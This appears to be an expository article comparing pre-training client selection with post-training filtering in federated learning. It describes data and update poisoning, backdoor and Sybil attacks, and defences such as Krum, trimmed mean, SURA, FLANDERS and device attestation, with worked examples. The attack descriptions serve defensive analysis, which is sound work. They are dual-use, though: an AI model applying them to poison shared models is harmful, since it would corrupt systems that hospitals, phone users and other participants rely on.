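# Choosing trustworthy clients before training in federated learning

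## How federated learning chooses clients, and what a malicious client can do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. A central server chooses which devices or organisations (clients) take part and sends them the model. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model (an update), and the server combines these updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold photographs and typed text too private or too bulky to copy into a data centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google went on to use the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple in its QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" voice trigger. It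 also describes how hospitals could train diagnostic models together and how banks could train fraud-detection models together.

In federated learning, the data stays with its owners, so the server cannot inspect what a client trained on. Anyone who controls a client can therefore introduce false data or false updates into the shared model, which is called poisoning. A defender can try to stop this by deciding beforehand who may take part (pre-training selection), or by letting the chosen clients train and then discarding or down-weighting updates that look suspicious (post-training filtering). Which of these can work, and against which attackers, depends on what information the server has at each point in a training cycle.

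### One round of federated averaging

Training usually takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks some of the currently eligible clients, and they download the current model. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own examples. It goes through them in small batches, adjusting the model's parameters after each batch to reduce the error, and makes one or more passes over its data. The clients upload their results, and the server averages them into a new shared model.

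McMahan and colleagues called this algorithm federated averaging, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe it as the most widely used way to combine updates. The averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad m_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that client $k$ has after local training, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $m_t$ is the number of examples the chosen clients hold between them. (Early copies of the paper sum over all clients, chosen or not. An erratum in the later text of *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* (2016) corrects this, and the old formula still circulates.) A client may equally well send the difference from the model it downloaded, since the server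 knows the starting point.

Take a model with a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients. Client A has 600 examples and ends its training at 0.60. Client B has 300 and ends at 0.40. Client C has 100 and ends at 0.90. The new shared value is

$$0.6 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.57$$

C proposed a much larger change than the others, but with a tenth of the data it had only a tenth of the weight in the average. If C returns 5.00 instead, the average becomes 0.98, well above anything A or B proposed. The formula doesn't limit what a client can send. The server also has no direct way to check the weights, because each client normally reports its own $n_k$ and the server never receives the data.

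### Random selection

In the original algorithm, the server picks clients at random each round, with every client equally likely to be picked. With $K$ clients and a chosen fraction $C$, it picks $C \cdot K$ of them (at least one).

McMahan and colleagues used only a fraction of the clients in each round, for efficiency. They trained a small image network to recognise handwritten digits, with the data split deliberately unevenly over 100 clients, and counted the rounds it took to reach 99% accuracy. It took 956 rounds with one client per round, 206 with ten, 200 with twenty and 97 with all 100. Going from ten clients to twenty doubled the traffic per round but saved only six rounds. Using all 100 required 9,700 uploads in total, compared with 2,060 for ten per round. They settled on a tenth of the clients for most of their experiments.

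Random selection has other advantages. In the simplest variant, where each client computes a single gradient, it gives the right answer on average. It also needs no information about the clients. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) points out that more sophisticated methods reduce privacy because the server must learn things about clients, such as how long they take to train or how stable their connection is. A uniform draw is also hard to manipulate, because a client cannot improve its chances by making itself look more attractive. An attacker can only improve its chances by registering more clients.

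*A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) repeats the common criticism that random selection picks slow clients and clients whose data is similar to what the model has already seen plenty of. Random selection is also a security problem because it admits malicious clients in proportion to their numbers. If 1% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 100 clients per round, about 63% of rounds will include at least one malicious client.

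Even the default scheme filters clients before the random draw. A phone typically reports for training only when it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. A scheme that selects for trust adds conditions to this filter.

### Cross-device and cross-silo federations

How much a server can know about a client depends heavily on the kind of federation. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts their number at anywhere from two to hundreds. The server can address each one by name, and each may take part in every round.

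In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 chosen per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds completed within one to ten days. They expect 5% or more of the chosen devices to drop out of each round. The server does not index devices by identifier, and a device will probably take part in training a given model only once.

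Selecting clients by past behaviour requires a record of that behaviour. A hospital that has taken part in 500 rounds has left 500 updates, while a phone has left at most one, with no lasting identity attached. An attacker who controls one phone may get only one chance to poison the model, and that attempt has little effect, whereas one corrupt hospital among ten can attack in every round and adjust as it goes. Many real federations will fall between these two cases. A carmaker's fleet, for example, has very many clients, but all of them have serial numbers. A designer should therefore check separately whether clients have lasting identities and whether they return, instead of inferring both from the "cross-device" or "cross-silo" label.

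### What an attacker can do with a client

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training data. The standard laboratory case is label flipping, in which the attacker swaps the labels on a client's images and the client's unmodified software trains on the wrong labels. In update poisoning, the attacker changes what the client sends, as with client C's 5.00. Every data-poisoning attack ends in a bad update, so a defence that could stop all bad updates would cover both. Avent and colleagues conjecture that update poisoning is strictly stronger than data poisoning, though they knew of no formal proof. They also suggest that far more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning. This is plausible because misleading a sensor is easier than rewriting the training program.

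Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything. In the extreme case, called Byzantine, malicious clients may send any values, and training can converge to a poor model or fail to converge. A backdoor attack changes the model's answers on a few inputs the attacker chooses and leaves its general accuracy intact. The standard example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but otherwise works normally.

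Backdoors are the worse problem for a server operator because overall accuracy stays high and the updates that carry the backdoor can look much like honest ones. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhagoji and co-workers in which attackers holding 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors. They add that a single poisoned round can be enough, and that in one variant of federated learning, backdoors planted in a single attack lasted for tens of rounds. This gives some support to keeping attackers out from the start, but the screening would have to be very reliable, since admitting a malicious client even once may be enough to let a backdoor in.

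In a Sybil attack one attacker poses as many clients. Suppose 100,000 real phones are enrolled and someone registers 10,000 emulated ones from a rack of computers. Under random selection that person now fills about 9% of the places in every round. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, use the term more broadly, for real attackers who join forces as well. The narrower meaning is the useful one for selection, because a check that ties each client to one physical device or one legal entity defeats the rack of emulators and does nothing about a conspiracy of genuine participants. (A dishonest server can invent clients too, which is a separate worry.)

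### Malicious owners, hijacked devices and broken sensors

A malicious client is one whose data or updates an attacker controls, possibly without the owner's knowledge. The attacker may be the owner, which is plausible in cross-silo federations because participants can be business competitors. An honest owner's phone or hospital server may also carry someone else's malware. Faulty equipment can cause harm without an attacker, as when a camera's software inverts the pixels before training. The server still receives a harmful update and cannot directly detect the cause. Avent and colleagues think such failures do less damage than attacks but may well be more common.

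A post-training filter can't tell these clients apart, because it examines only their updates. That may be fine for the current round, since a bad update does the same harm whatever its cause, and techniques built for the worst case also handle accidents. The cause matters when the server chooses clients before training. Checking the owner's identity makes a saboteur easier to hold accountable, but it doesn't detect malware on a well-known hospital's machine. Checking that the device runs genuine software helps against malware, but not against an owner who feeds false data to genuine software, or against a dirty lens. The remedies also differ, since a permanent ban makes sense for a saboteur but is a poor response to a sensor that needs replacing.

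### Honest clients that look odd: non-IID data

These cases are harder to tell apart because honest clients mostly don't resemble one another. Data is independent and identically distributed (IID) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. In federated learning, each client's data comes from one user, one region or one hospital, so it is non-IID. In the notation of McMahan and colleagues, let $f(w)$ be the model's average error over everybody's data and $F_k(w)$ its average error on client $k$'s data. With IID data, $F_k$ equals $f$ in expectation. With non-IID data, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$, and a client that honestly minimises its own error may make the shared model worse for other clients.

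Avent and colleagues sort the differences into several kinds:

- The inputs differ. People write the same word with a different slant or stroke width.
- The mix of labels differs. Kangaroos turn up in Australian photographs and in zoos, and hardly anywhere else.
- The same label covers different inputs. A parked car in winter is under snow in some places only.
- The same input gets different labels, for instance when people disagree about the sentiment of a sentence.
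- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

The lopsided split in the digit experiment was of the second kind. The researchers sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each client two, so most clients had images of only two digits. With ten clients per round, the network needed 206 rounds to reach its target, compared with 18 when every client had a fair mix. Natural variation can do much less harm. On a text-prediction task built from Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role, federated averaging gained far more over its baseline on the uneven data than on a shuffled version. Most experiments use artificial splits by label, so published results on odd-looking clients may not apply to naturally uneven data.

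Non-IID data makes it harder to tell attackers from honest clients. A client that holds the only examples of the digit 7 will send an unusual update, and so will an attacker. Rejecting unusual updates may prevent the model from learning to recognise 7s, but accepting them makes attacks easier to hide. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list non-IID data among the factors that make poisoning easier and weaken the standard defences. Selecting clients before training has the same problem, because any rule that prefers clients resembling the majority will also turn away honest clients with unusual data.

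### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so many designs also hide individual updates from the server. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates. Training can continue as before because the averaging formula requires only sums.

Clients can hide their values with random masks that cancel when the server adds the messages. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. In the three-client example, each client first multiplies its value by its number of examples, giving 360 for A, 120 for B and 90 for C. Suppose A and B share the number 17, A and C share −5, and B and C share 40. A sends 360 + 17 − 5 = 372, B sends 120 − 17 + 40 = 143, and C sends 90 + 5 − 40 = 55. The server adds the three messages to get 570, then divides by the 1,000 examples (a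 total it can obtain in the same way) to get 0.57, as before. C's figure of 90 stays hidden from the server. Real protocols draw the masks from an enormous range and let the sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so that a masked message looks like random noise.

When a phone drops out, the masks it shares with its partners don't cancel. The protocol by Bonawitz and co-workers, used for cross-device training, handles this by having each client split its secrets into pieces and give them to the other clients beforehand. If enough clients remain, they can rebuild the missing client's secrets.

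Avent and colleagues list several limits of secure aggregation. The server must behave honestly while the clients set up their keys, and the sum itself may still leak information. The protocol also cannot check that the inputs to the sum are well formed, which matters for poisoning. If C puts in 500 instead of 90, the server gets a total of 980 and cannot tell which client is responsible. A filter that compares individual updates cannot work because the server sees only their sum. But the server can still know which clients it admitted to the round, so secure aggregation hinders post-training filtering far more than it hinders choosing clients beforehand.

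### Where each defence acts

The table follows one round from the server's side. It assumes an honest server.

| Moment in the round | What the server can observe | Defence that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of clients | Identity, if clients have one; evidence about the device and its software; answers to questions the server puts; records from earlier rounds | Pre-training selection |
| Broadcast and local training | Who downloaded the model and how long they take | Neither |
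| Upload, before averaging | Every update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Post-training filtering |
| After averaging | How the new model performs on test data that the server holds | Too late for either, though the server can go back to the previous model |

Pre-training selection relies entirely on indirect evidence, because the harmful update does not exist yet, and a client with a clean history may still send a poisoned one. Post-training filtering can examine the update itself, but by then the client has used battery and bandwidth, and the server still has no access to the data. In the general scheme that Németh and colleagues describe, the server asks every client for some value, applies a rule to the answers and sends the model only to the clients it picks. They warn that this creates a new way to attack the system, because malicious clients can change their behaviour or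 their data to improve their chances of being picked.

The literature uses the term "client selection" loosely. Németh and colleagues apply it to a method that tests each returned model on the server's own validation data and gives the poor ones less weight. By the timeline above, that is post-training filtering, so a reader comparing published schemes has to check which row of the table each one belongs in. The rows are also connected, because the records from earlier rounds that a server uses to choose clients usually come from its own filter. A trust score therefore mostly reflects the results of filtering after previous rounds of training.

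## What it costs to train first and filter afterwards

Methods that select clients for speed, battery or useful data usually choose before training, so that devices don't do useless work. Defences against poisoning mostly choose after training. Gouissem and colleagues draw this contrast in their survey and criticise the defences because letting every client train first may waste the clients' resources. They add that many of these techniques cannot stop a malicious client from joining.

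How serious the waste is depends on whose work is lost. An attacker who makes up an update needn't train, and one who does train pays for the electricity, unless the device is hijacked and its owner pays instead. The federation loses a place in the round, the bandwidth for the upload and the time spent waiting. Honest clients lose their work only when the filter discards their updates too. Some filters discard nearly all honest updates and others almost none, so the amount of honest work wasted has to be checked for each filter.

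### Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, the best-known filter, and proved that ordinary averaging cannot withstand even one attacker. With $n$ equally weighted clients, an attacker who knows the other updates can send $n$ times the value it wants, minus the sum of the other updates, and the average will equal that value.

An obvious repair is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That works against one attacker and fails against two. One attacker sends an enormous value, which drags the centre of the whole group away from the honest updates, and the accomplice sends a value at the new centre and wins. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates:

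1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of the $n$ updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand. The sum is that update's score.
3. It takes the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and drops all the others.

Suppose the model has one parameter and seven clients propose changes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 5.0 and 5.1, the last two malicious. With $f=2$, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09, while 5.0 scores about 26.7 because only one of its neighbours is close. Krum therefore returns 1.0, compared with a plain average of 2.24 and an average of 1.12 for the five honest values.

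Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$. Of the $n-f-2$ neighbours in a score, at most $f$ can be malicious, so at least $n-2f-2$ are honest, and the condition ensures that there is at least one. Krum can then select a malicious update only if it lies close to honest ones, which limits the damage. The filtering adds no work for the clients, but the server's work grows as $n^2d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters (the exact bound in the paper is $n^2(d+\log n)$). With ten clients, the server compares 45 pairs of updates, and with a thousand it compares 499,500.

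Filtering after training wastes the work of clients whose updates are discarded. With ten clients, three of them malicious, Krum discards nine updates, at least six of them honest. The survey's complaint is right about this filter, and the resulting model is less accurate. Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the data spread unevenly over 50 clients. With no attackers, averaging reached 77.02% accuracy and Krum reached 63.40%.

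Besides the condition on $f$, Krum's proof assumes that the honest updates are independent draws around the same true gradient, and that their typical distance from it is less than the gradient's length divided by a factor $\eta(n,f)$. For ten clients, three of them attackers, $\eta$ is about 9.1. Clients can reduce the noise by averaging over larger batches, but cutting it to a ninth takes batches about 81 times as large, and the limit tightens as the model converges because the true gradient shrinks. Non-IID data violates the assumption of a shared gradient. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, an attack computed with knowledge of Krum reduced the model's accuracy under Krum to 10%, the level of guessing, with only a tenth of the clients malicious.

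In practice, servers often use Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates and so discards fewer of them than Krum. Multi-Krum had no proof for years, until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in realistic conditions.

### Trimmed mean

In trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the remaining $n-2k$. In the seven-client example with $k=2$, it drops 0.8, 1.0, 5.0 and 5.1 and averages the rest to get 1.27. This is somewhat too high because the server dropped two honest low values along with the two malicious high ones.

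Trimmed mean may keep a client's value for one parameter and discard it for the next. This gives it a technical advantage over Krum, which returns one client's update whole. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule of that kind can meet a robustness standard defined for each parameter separately. But trimmed mean doesn't identify malicious clients, so a server that also wants to select clients has no judgment of them to record.

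Both filters require the operator to estimate the number of attackers. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) notes this requirement for trimmed mean, and Gouissem and colleagues object to Krum and Multi-Krum on the same ground. If the estimate is too high, the filter discards honest clients' updates, and if it is too low, attackers' updates get through. With ten clients, trimmed mean keeps four of the ten values for each parameter when $k$ is 3, but only two when $k$ is 4.

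### Newer filters

Later filters try to judge each client and keep every one that passes. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one called SafeFL in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*. During the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server records how the shared model changes. It then constructs 100 artificial examples that would reproduce those changes if the model were trained on them, and from then on it tests every client's model on these examples. One variant groups clients by their error on the examples and keeps the largest group. On CIFAR-10, with 30 of 100 clients malicious, this variant classified every client correctly under three attacks, and 96% of clients correctly when the attackers mixed two attacks.

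The same tests show how much honest work older filters can lose. When nobody attacked, a clustering filter called FLAME still flagged 43% of the clients on CIFAR-10, and one called FLDetector flagged 35%. SafeFL's other variant flags every client whose error is above the median, which means half of them in every round, attack or no attack. (The paper nevertheless credits this variant with 94% accuracy when there are no attackers, which is hard to square with the rule as described.)

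SafeFL ignores a flagged client for that round only. Dou and colleagues defend this by arguing that attackers may behave well in some rounds, and that permanent removal would also shut out honest clients flagged by mistake. But the 30 malicious clients then train again in each of 1,500 rounds, so the server collects 45,000 unwanted updates. This is a clear example of the survey's complaint, and it happens because the server keeps no record of flagged clients, which it could use to stop inviting them.

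SURA, a filter introduced in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the ideal of keeping all honest clients' work. The server holds ten clean, labelled images. It deliberately worsens each client's model on these images in twelve small steps and measures how far the error rises. The error tends to rise more in models with a backdoor, so the server rejects any client whose rise is far above the round's median. Many image networks keep running statistics of the data they process, which the probing distorts, so the server restores them before measuring the error. In a matched comparison, restoring these statistics alone cut the mean attack success rate from 29% to 0.83%.

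The main test used CIFAR-100, a similar image set with a hundred classes, and 20 clients, four of them malicious, all taking part in every round. Averaged over six kinds of backdoor:

| Method | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.32% | 53.27% |
| Multi-Krum | 81.64% | 43.59% |
| SURA | 0.53% | 52.43% |
| Averaging with the four attackers left out from the start | 0.29% | 52.71% |

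SURA rejected 95.2% of malicious clients and 1.65% of honest ones, and a round took 1.157 times as long as with plain averaging. The last row shows what perfect selection before training would achieve, and SURA comes within about a quarter of a percentage point of it on both measures. But when Kim and colleagues used the same settings with a different network and dataset, the mean attack success rate rose to 26.13%. That was still lower than the rate for a rival filter that used 500 clean images, but too high for any operator to accept as protection against backdoors.

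### The gap of 5%

Wan and colleagues give what looks like direct evidence that filtering costs accuracy even when it makes no mistakes. Their example has 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and the server chooses ten per round. They compare three procedures:

- Choose ten at random and average everything.
- Choose ten at random and discard every malicious update before averaging.
- Choose ten honest clients and average everything.

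Perfectly filtering out dishonest clients' updates after training led to slower convergence than choosing honest clients from the start, and the final model was about 5% less accurate. The paper reporting this result argues that a rational server should therefore choose clients likely to be honest. It proposes MAB-RFL, which uses the filter's past results to learn which clients to invite.

The comparison isn't a fair one, because the two procedures average different numbers of updates. A random ten contains three malicious clients on average, so the perfect filter leaves seven honest updates against ten. In every other respect the procedures match. Both use only honest updates, and if the honest clients are themselves chosen at random, the seven and the ten come from the same 35 clients with the same chances. Neither average leans towards any particular client, but the average of seven is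 noisier. For draws without replacement, the ratio of sampling variances is

$$\frac{1/7 - 1/35}{1/10 - 1/35} = 1.6$$

So the whole gap comes from the smaller number of updates, or from chance. The SURA test fits this explanation, since the filter and the perfect selection both had 16 honest clients and their accuracy differed by 0.28 percentage points. Chance is possible because Wan and colleagues call their comparison a toy example and give neither the dataset nor the number of runs. The effect of three extra updates also depends on the task. In the digit experiment by McMahan and colleagues, doubling the number of clients per round from ten to twenty hardly helped.

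A server can close the gap by inviting more clients. If 30% of clients are malicious, it must invite 10/0.7, or about 14.3, to get ten usable updates on average, and 18 to be at least 95% sure of getting ten. I would therefore restate the finding to say that a perfect filter can match perfect selection at this share of malicious clients, but needs on average 43% more local trainings and uploads.

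### Rounds with too many attackers

An average of three malicious clients in ten hides a good deal of variation, and Krum's guarantee covers at most three in a round of ten. The number of malicious clients $X$ in a random draw without replacement follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X \ge 4) = \sum_{x=4}^{10} \frac{\binom{15}{x}\binom{35}{10-x}}{\binom{50}{10}} \approx 0.34$$

So Krum works without its guarantee in about a third of all rounds, although the attackers' share of the population (15 of 50) is well within the limit. The attack can still fail in those rounds. With $f$ set to 3, each score covers five neighbours, so four or five attackers need honest updates nearby to score well. But if six attackers send identical updates, each has five neighbours at distance zero and therefore a score of zero, which no honest update can beat. At least six attackers are drawn in about 3%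 of rounds, and one such round may be enough to plant a backdoor.

Trimmed mean with $k=4$ can tolerate one more attacker, but it then averages only two values per parameter, and 12.5% of rounds still exceed its limit. Larger rounds help more. If the server draws 20 clients instead of ten, Krum's limit rises to eight, and only about 6% of rounds exceed it. Cross-silo federations can avoid the problem by having every client take part in every round. In other federations, verifying that fewer than half of all clients are malicious does not guarantee that a particular round stays within the limit.

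### What a check before training may cost

A check before training reduces the number of attackers in the draw, but it uses resources and misclassifies some clients. Let the resources used by one local training, including the upload, be the unit. Let $p$ be the share of malicious clients among the candidates, $s$ the share of malicious clients that the check refuses, $h$ the share of honest clients that it refuses by mistake, and $c$ the resources used by one check. Assume that a perfect filter runs after training, with or without the check.

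With $p=0.3$, $s=0.8$ and $h=0.05$, a hundred candidates turn out as follows:

| | Filter only | Check, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients that train | 70 | 66.5 |
| Malicious clients that train | 30 | 6 |
| Malicious share of those that train | 30% | 8.3% |
| Trainings per usable update | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| Checks per usable update | 0 | 1.50 |

The check saves 0.34 trainings per usable update and takes 1.5 checks to do it, so it pays if one check costs less than 22.5% of one training. The general condition turns out to be very simple:

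$$\frac{c + p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-h)}{(1-p)(1-h)} < \frac{1}{1-p} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < p\,(s-h)$$

If local training takes ten minutes, a check may take up to two and a quarter minutes. But if only 1% of clients are malicious, the same check must take less than four and a half seconds, or 0.75% of the training time. Saved computation alone will therefore hardly ever justify a check in a federation with few attackers. A check that refuses honest and malicious clients at the same rate is useless, however fast it is.

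The model leaves out several things, and they don't all push in the same direction.

Reuse favours the check. A hospital that passes once and then trains for 20 rounds spreads the cost over all of them, and the limit rises from 0.225 trainings to 4.5. A phone that trains once gets no such discount. (A filter's verdicts can be reused too, if the server keeps them and the client comes back under the same identity, so part of this advantage belongs to memory and not to checking early.)

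Checking clients before training also reduces the share of accepted updates that are malicious. If the filter after training performs as SURA did in its main test, about 2% of the updates it accepts would be malicious without the check, compared with about 0.4% with it. This assumes that the two defences make independent mistakes. An attacker who gets past the check is probably also better than average at getting past the filter, so the true improvement may well be smaller.

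One disadvantage of the check is that it excludes some honest clients' data. The calculation treats the 5% of honest clients that the check refuses as interchangeable with the rest. If they are the clinics with old scanners, or the only speakers of a dialect, the shared model may never learn what their data would have taught it, and no amount of extra training by other clients makes up for that.

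Finally, the model counts all the resources used in a malicious client's training. That is reasonable for the server, which uses up places, bandwidth and time on that client. But a perfect filter wastes none of the honest owners' work, so for them a check before training can only add to the burden of taking part. The survey's criticism about wasted client resources therefore applies most strongly to filters that discard honest updates. A check before training doesn't fix that problem, though it may allow the operator to set the filter less strictly.

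### Repairing a poisoned model

If an attack gets past the filter and someone notices later, the straightforward repair is to go back to a model saved before the attack and repeat the training. With ten clients per round and a backdoor that went unnoticed for 60 rounds, the repair takes 600 local training runs, nearly all by honest clients. For a model with ten million parameters at four bytes each, every upload is 40 megabytes, so the 600 uploads total 24 gigabytes.

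By comparison, checking all 50 clients takes about as much work as 11 trainings if each check takes the break-even 22.5% of a training. If the check lowers the chance of one such repair by two percentage points, it saves at least as much work on average as it takes, even if it saves no training in ordinary rounds. I think this is a better argument for checking early than the wasted rounds are, at least where attacks are rare but damaging.

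The calculation is optimistic in one respect because it assumes that repair is possible. The server must have kept old models and know roughly when the attack began, and the clients must come back, which phones may not do. The server could instead keep training with honest clients until the backdoor fades, but that can take tens of rounds, and people may be using the poisoned model in the meantime. If nobody discovers the backdoor, the model is never repaired, and any harm falls on the people who rely on it.

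### What filtering can do that an early check cannot

Unlike a check before training, filtering can catch a client that an attacker takes over later. Against such an attacker, a client's clean record is little evidence that it is still honest. In *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues pick a new random set of malicious clients in every round of their tests, because attackers can compromise an honest device at any time.

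Many filters also need no history. Krum, trimmed mean and SURA compare the updates from a single round, so they work even when a phone takes part only once.

The usual objection to comparing updates is that it requires an honest majority. Gabrielli and colleagues claim to avoid this requirement by making their filter, FLANDERS, depend on earlier rounds. It predicts each client's next model from those rounds and rejects the clients whose actual models are furthest from the prediction. This relies on honest training following a more regular path than models altered to do damage. For a client with no recent record, the filter uses the distance from the current shared model instead. In tests with 100 clients, 80 of them malicious, it rejected every malicious client and no honest one, on four image datasets and under four attacks. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 75 to 84% with the filter and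 11 to 21% without it.

This result warrants caution. When only 20% of clients were malicious, one attack on the digits left the filter doing worse than chance: 13% of the clients it rejected were malicious, compared with the 20% expected from rejecting clients at random. In every reported case, precision (the share of rejected clients that are malicious) equals recall (the share of malicious clients that are rejected). That happens only when the number of rejected clients matches the number of malicious ones, which suggests that the tests used the true number of attackers to decide how many clients to reject, even though the method is supposed to work without it. An attacker who knew which parameters the filter examines could also imitate its predictions, and accuracy on the digits then fell to 65% with FLANDERS, against 78% with plain averaging. The experiments cover only attacks meant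 to ruin the model as a whole, not backdoors. The forecasting also takes so much computation that Gabrielli and colleagues doubt it could be used with millions of devices, even though the server fits it to a sample of 500 parameters.

Privacy used to be a stronger objection to filtering after training, because all the filters described so far must read individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, avoid this conflict by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Beforehand, the server simulates honest and malicious training on separate data and fits a small classifier to tell the resulting updates apart. During a round, it runs the classifier on each encrypted update to produce an encrypted weight, which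 is near one for an honest update and near zero for a malicious one. The server then multiplies each update by its weight and adds up the results, without being able to read the updates or the weights.

With ten clients, half of them malicious, the classifiers reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of roughly 90 to 94%. The filter cut the success rate of a backdoor on traffic signs from almost 100% to below 25%. Filtering took 6 to 24 seconds per update on a laptop processor, and a complete aggregation took up to 26 seconds. Refreshing the encryption took another 23 to 33 seconds, but this can be done while the clients train.

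These times are more practical for ten hospitals than for ten thousand phones. At the same speed, processing a thousand updates one after another would take about two to seven hours, although a data centre could divide up the work. The classifier is trained on simulated examples of particular attacks, so those attacks have to be known in advance. Its verdicts also stay encrypted to protect clients, so the server cannot use them to build trust scores or decide which clients to invite next time.

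## Checking identity, system security and data before the first round

A new client has sent no updates to judge, so the server must rely on who the client is, what software its device runs and what it reports about its data. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), the usual entry test for phones checks battery and connection, which doesn't keep attackers out.

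### Registration

In a cross-silo federation, the operator can tie each client to a legal entity through a contract and give the client a secret key. This takes staff time for each organisation, which is manageable for ten hospitals. An attacker posing as five hospitals then needs five plausible institutions.

The client must later prove that it is the one that registered. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) describes a scheme in which the server checks this before training. It uses a Fiat-Shamir zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a client knows a secret without revealing it. In the basic version, the client holds a secret $s$ and publishes $v = s^2 \bmod n$, where $n$ is the product of two large primes.

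1. The client picks a random $r$ and sends $x = r^2 \bmod n$.
2. The server replies with 0 or 1, chosen at random.
3. For 0 the client sends $y = r$, and for 1 it sends $y = rs \bmod n$.
4. The server checks that $y^2$ equals $x$ or $xv$ respectively, modulo $n$.

With the toy values $n=77$ and $s=13$, the public number $v$ is 15. If $r=10$, the client sends $x=23$. When the server sends the challenge 1, the client replies with $y = 130 \bmod 77 = 53$. The check succeeds because $53^2$ and $23 \times 15$ both leave a remainder of 37 when divided by 77. Someone without the secret can prepare for either challenge but not both, so their chance of passing 20 repetitions is below one in a million.

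This stops an impostor, but not a dishonest hospital or malware that can use the hospital's key.

### Attestation

Phones are harder to register. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe Google's production system for Android phones, which was designed to let devices take part anonymously. The server therefore cannot ask who the user is. It asks for attestation instead, which is cryptographic evidence that the device and its software are genuine:

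1. The server sends a nonce, a number that it uses only once.
2. A trusted component examines the device and the app.
3. A key that ordinary apps cannot read signs the findings together with the nonce.
4. The server verifies the signature and the nonce, then compares the findings with its own policy.

The nonce prevents a client from replaying an old report. A sample report on the Android Developers Blog (2017) contains the nonce, the time, the app's name, hashes that identify the app and its signing certificate, and two yes-or-no verdicts on the device. It came from SafetyNet, which Google described as one part of a system for detecting abuse and has since replaced with Play Integrity. *Project Florida* (2023), a federated learning platform, requires a report from Play Integrity or Huawei's equivalent before a device can join a task.

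Attestation takes little computation, but it makes the operator depend on the phone makers' verdicts and excludes clients whose phones support neither service.

The rack of 10,000 emulated phones from the earlier Sybil example should fail this test. The attacker would need genuine phones, which would cost half a million dollars at 50 dollars each. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They explicitly exclude content farms, in which people use large numbers of unmodified phones to steer a model. These phones pass the test because they are genuine, even though the behaviour that produces their data is fake.

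Attestation shows that a phone is genuine but can't show whether it has enrolled more than once, so the server needs a separate limit on enrolments per device, which is awkward to combine with anonymity. An attacker can also use a genuine phone to produce the attestation report for an emulator, unless the report is tied to the connection the client uses for training. If a signing key leaks from one device, the attacker can forge reports until the verifier revokes the key.

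An attestation report made before the round doesn't show what the device does afterwards. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation to the training run. In its system, Sentinel, a recorder in a protected part of the processor logs the order in which the training program executes its steps and how it uses the data, gradients and model weights. The recorder signs this log together with the update, and the server discards the update if the log doesn't match the expected program.

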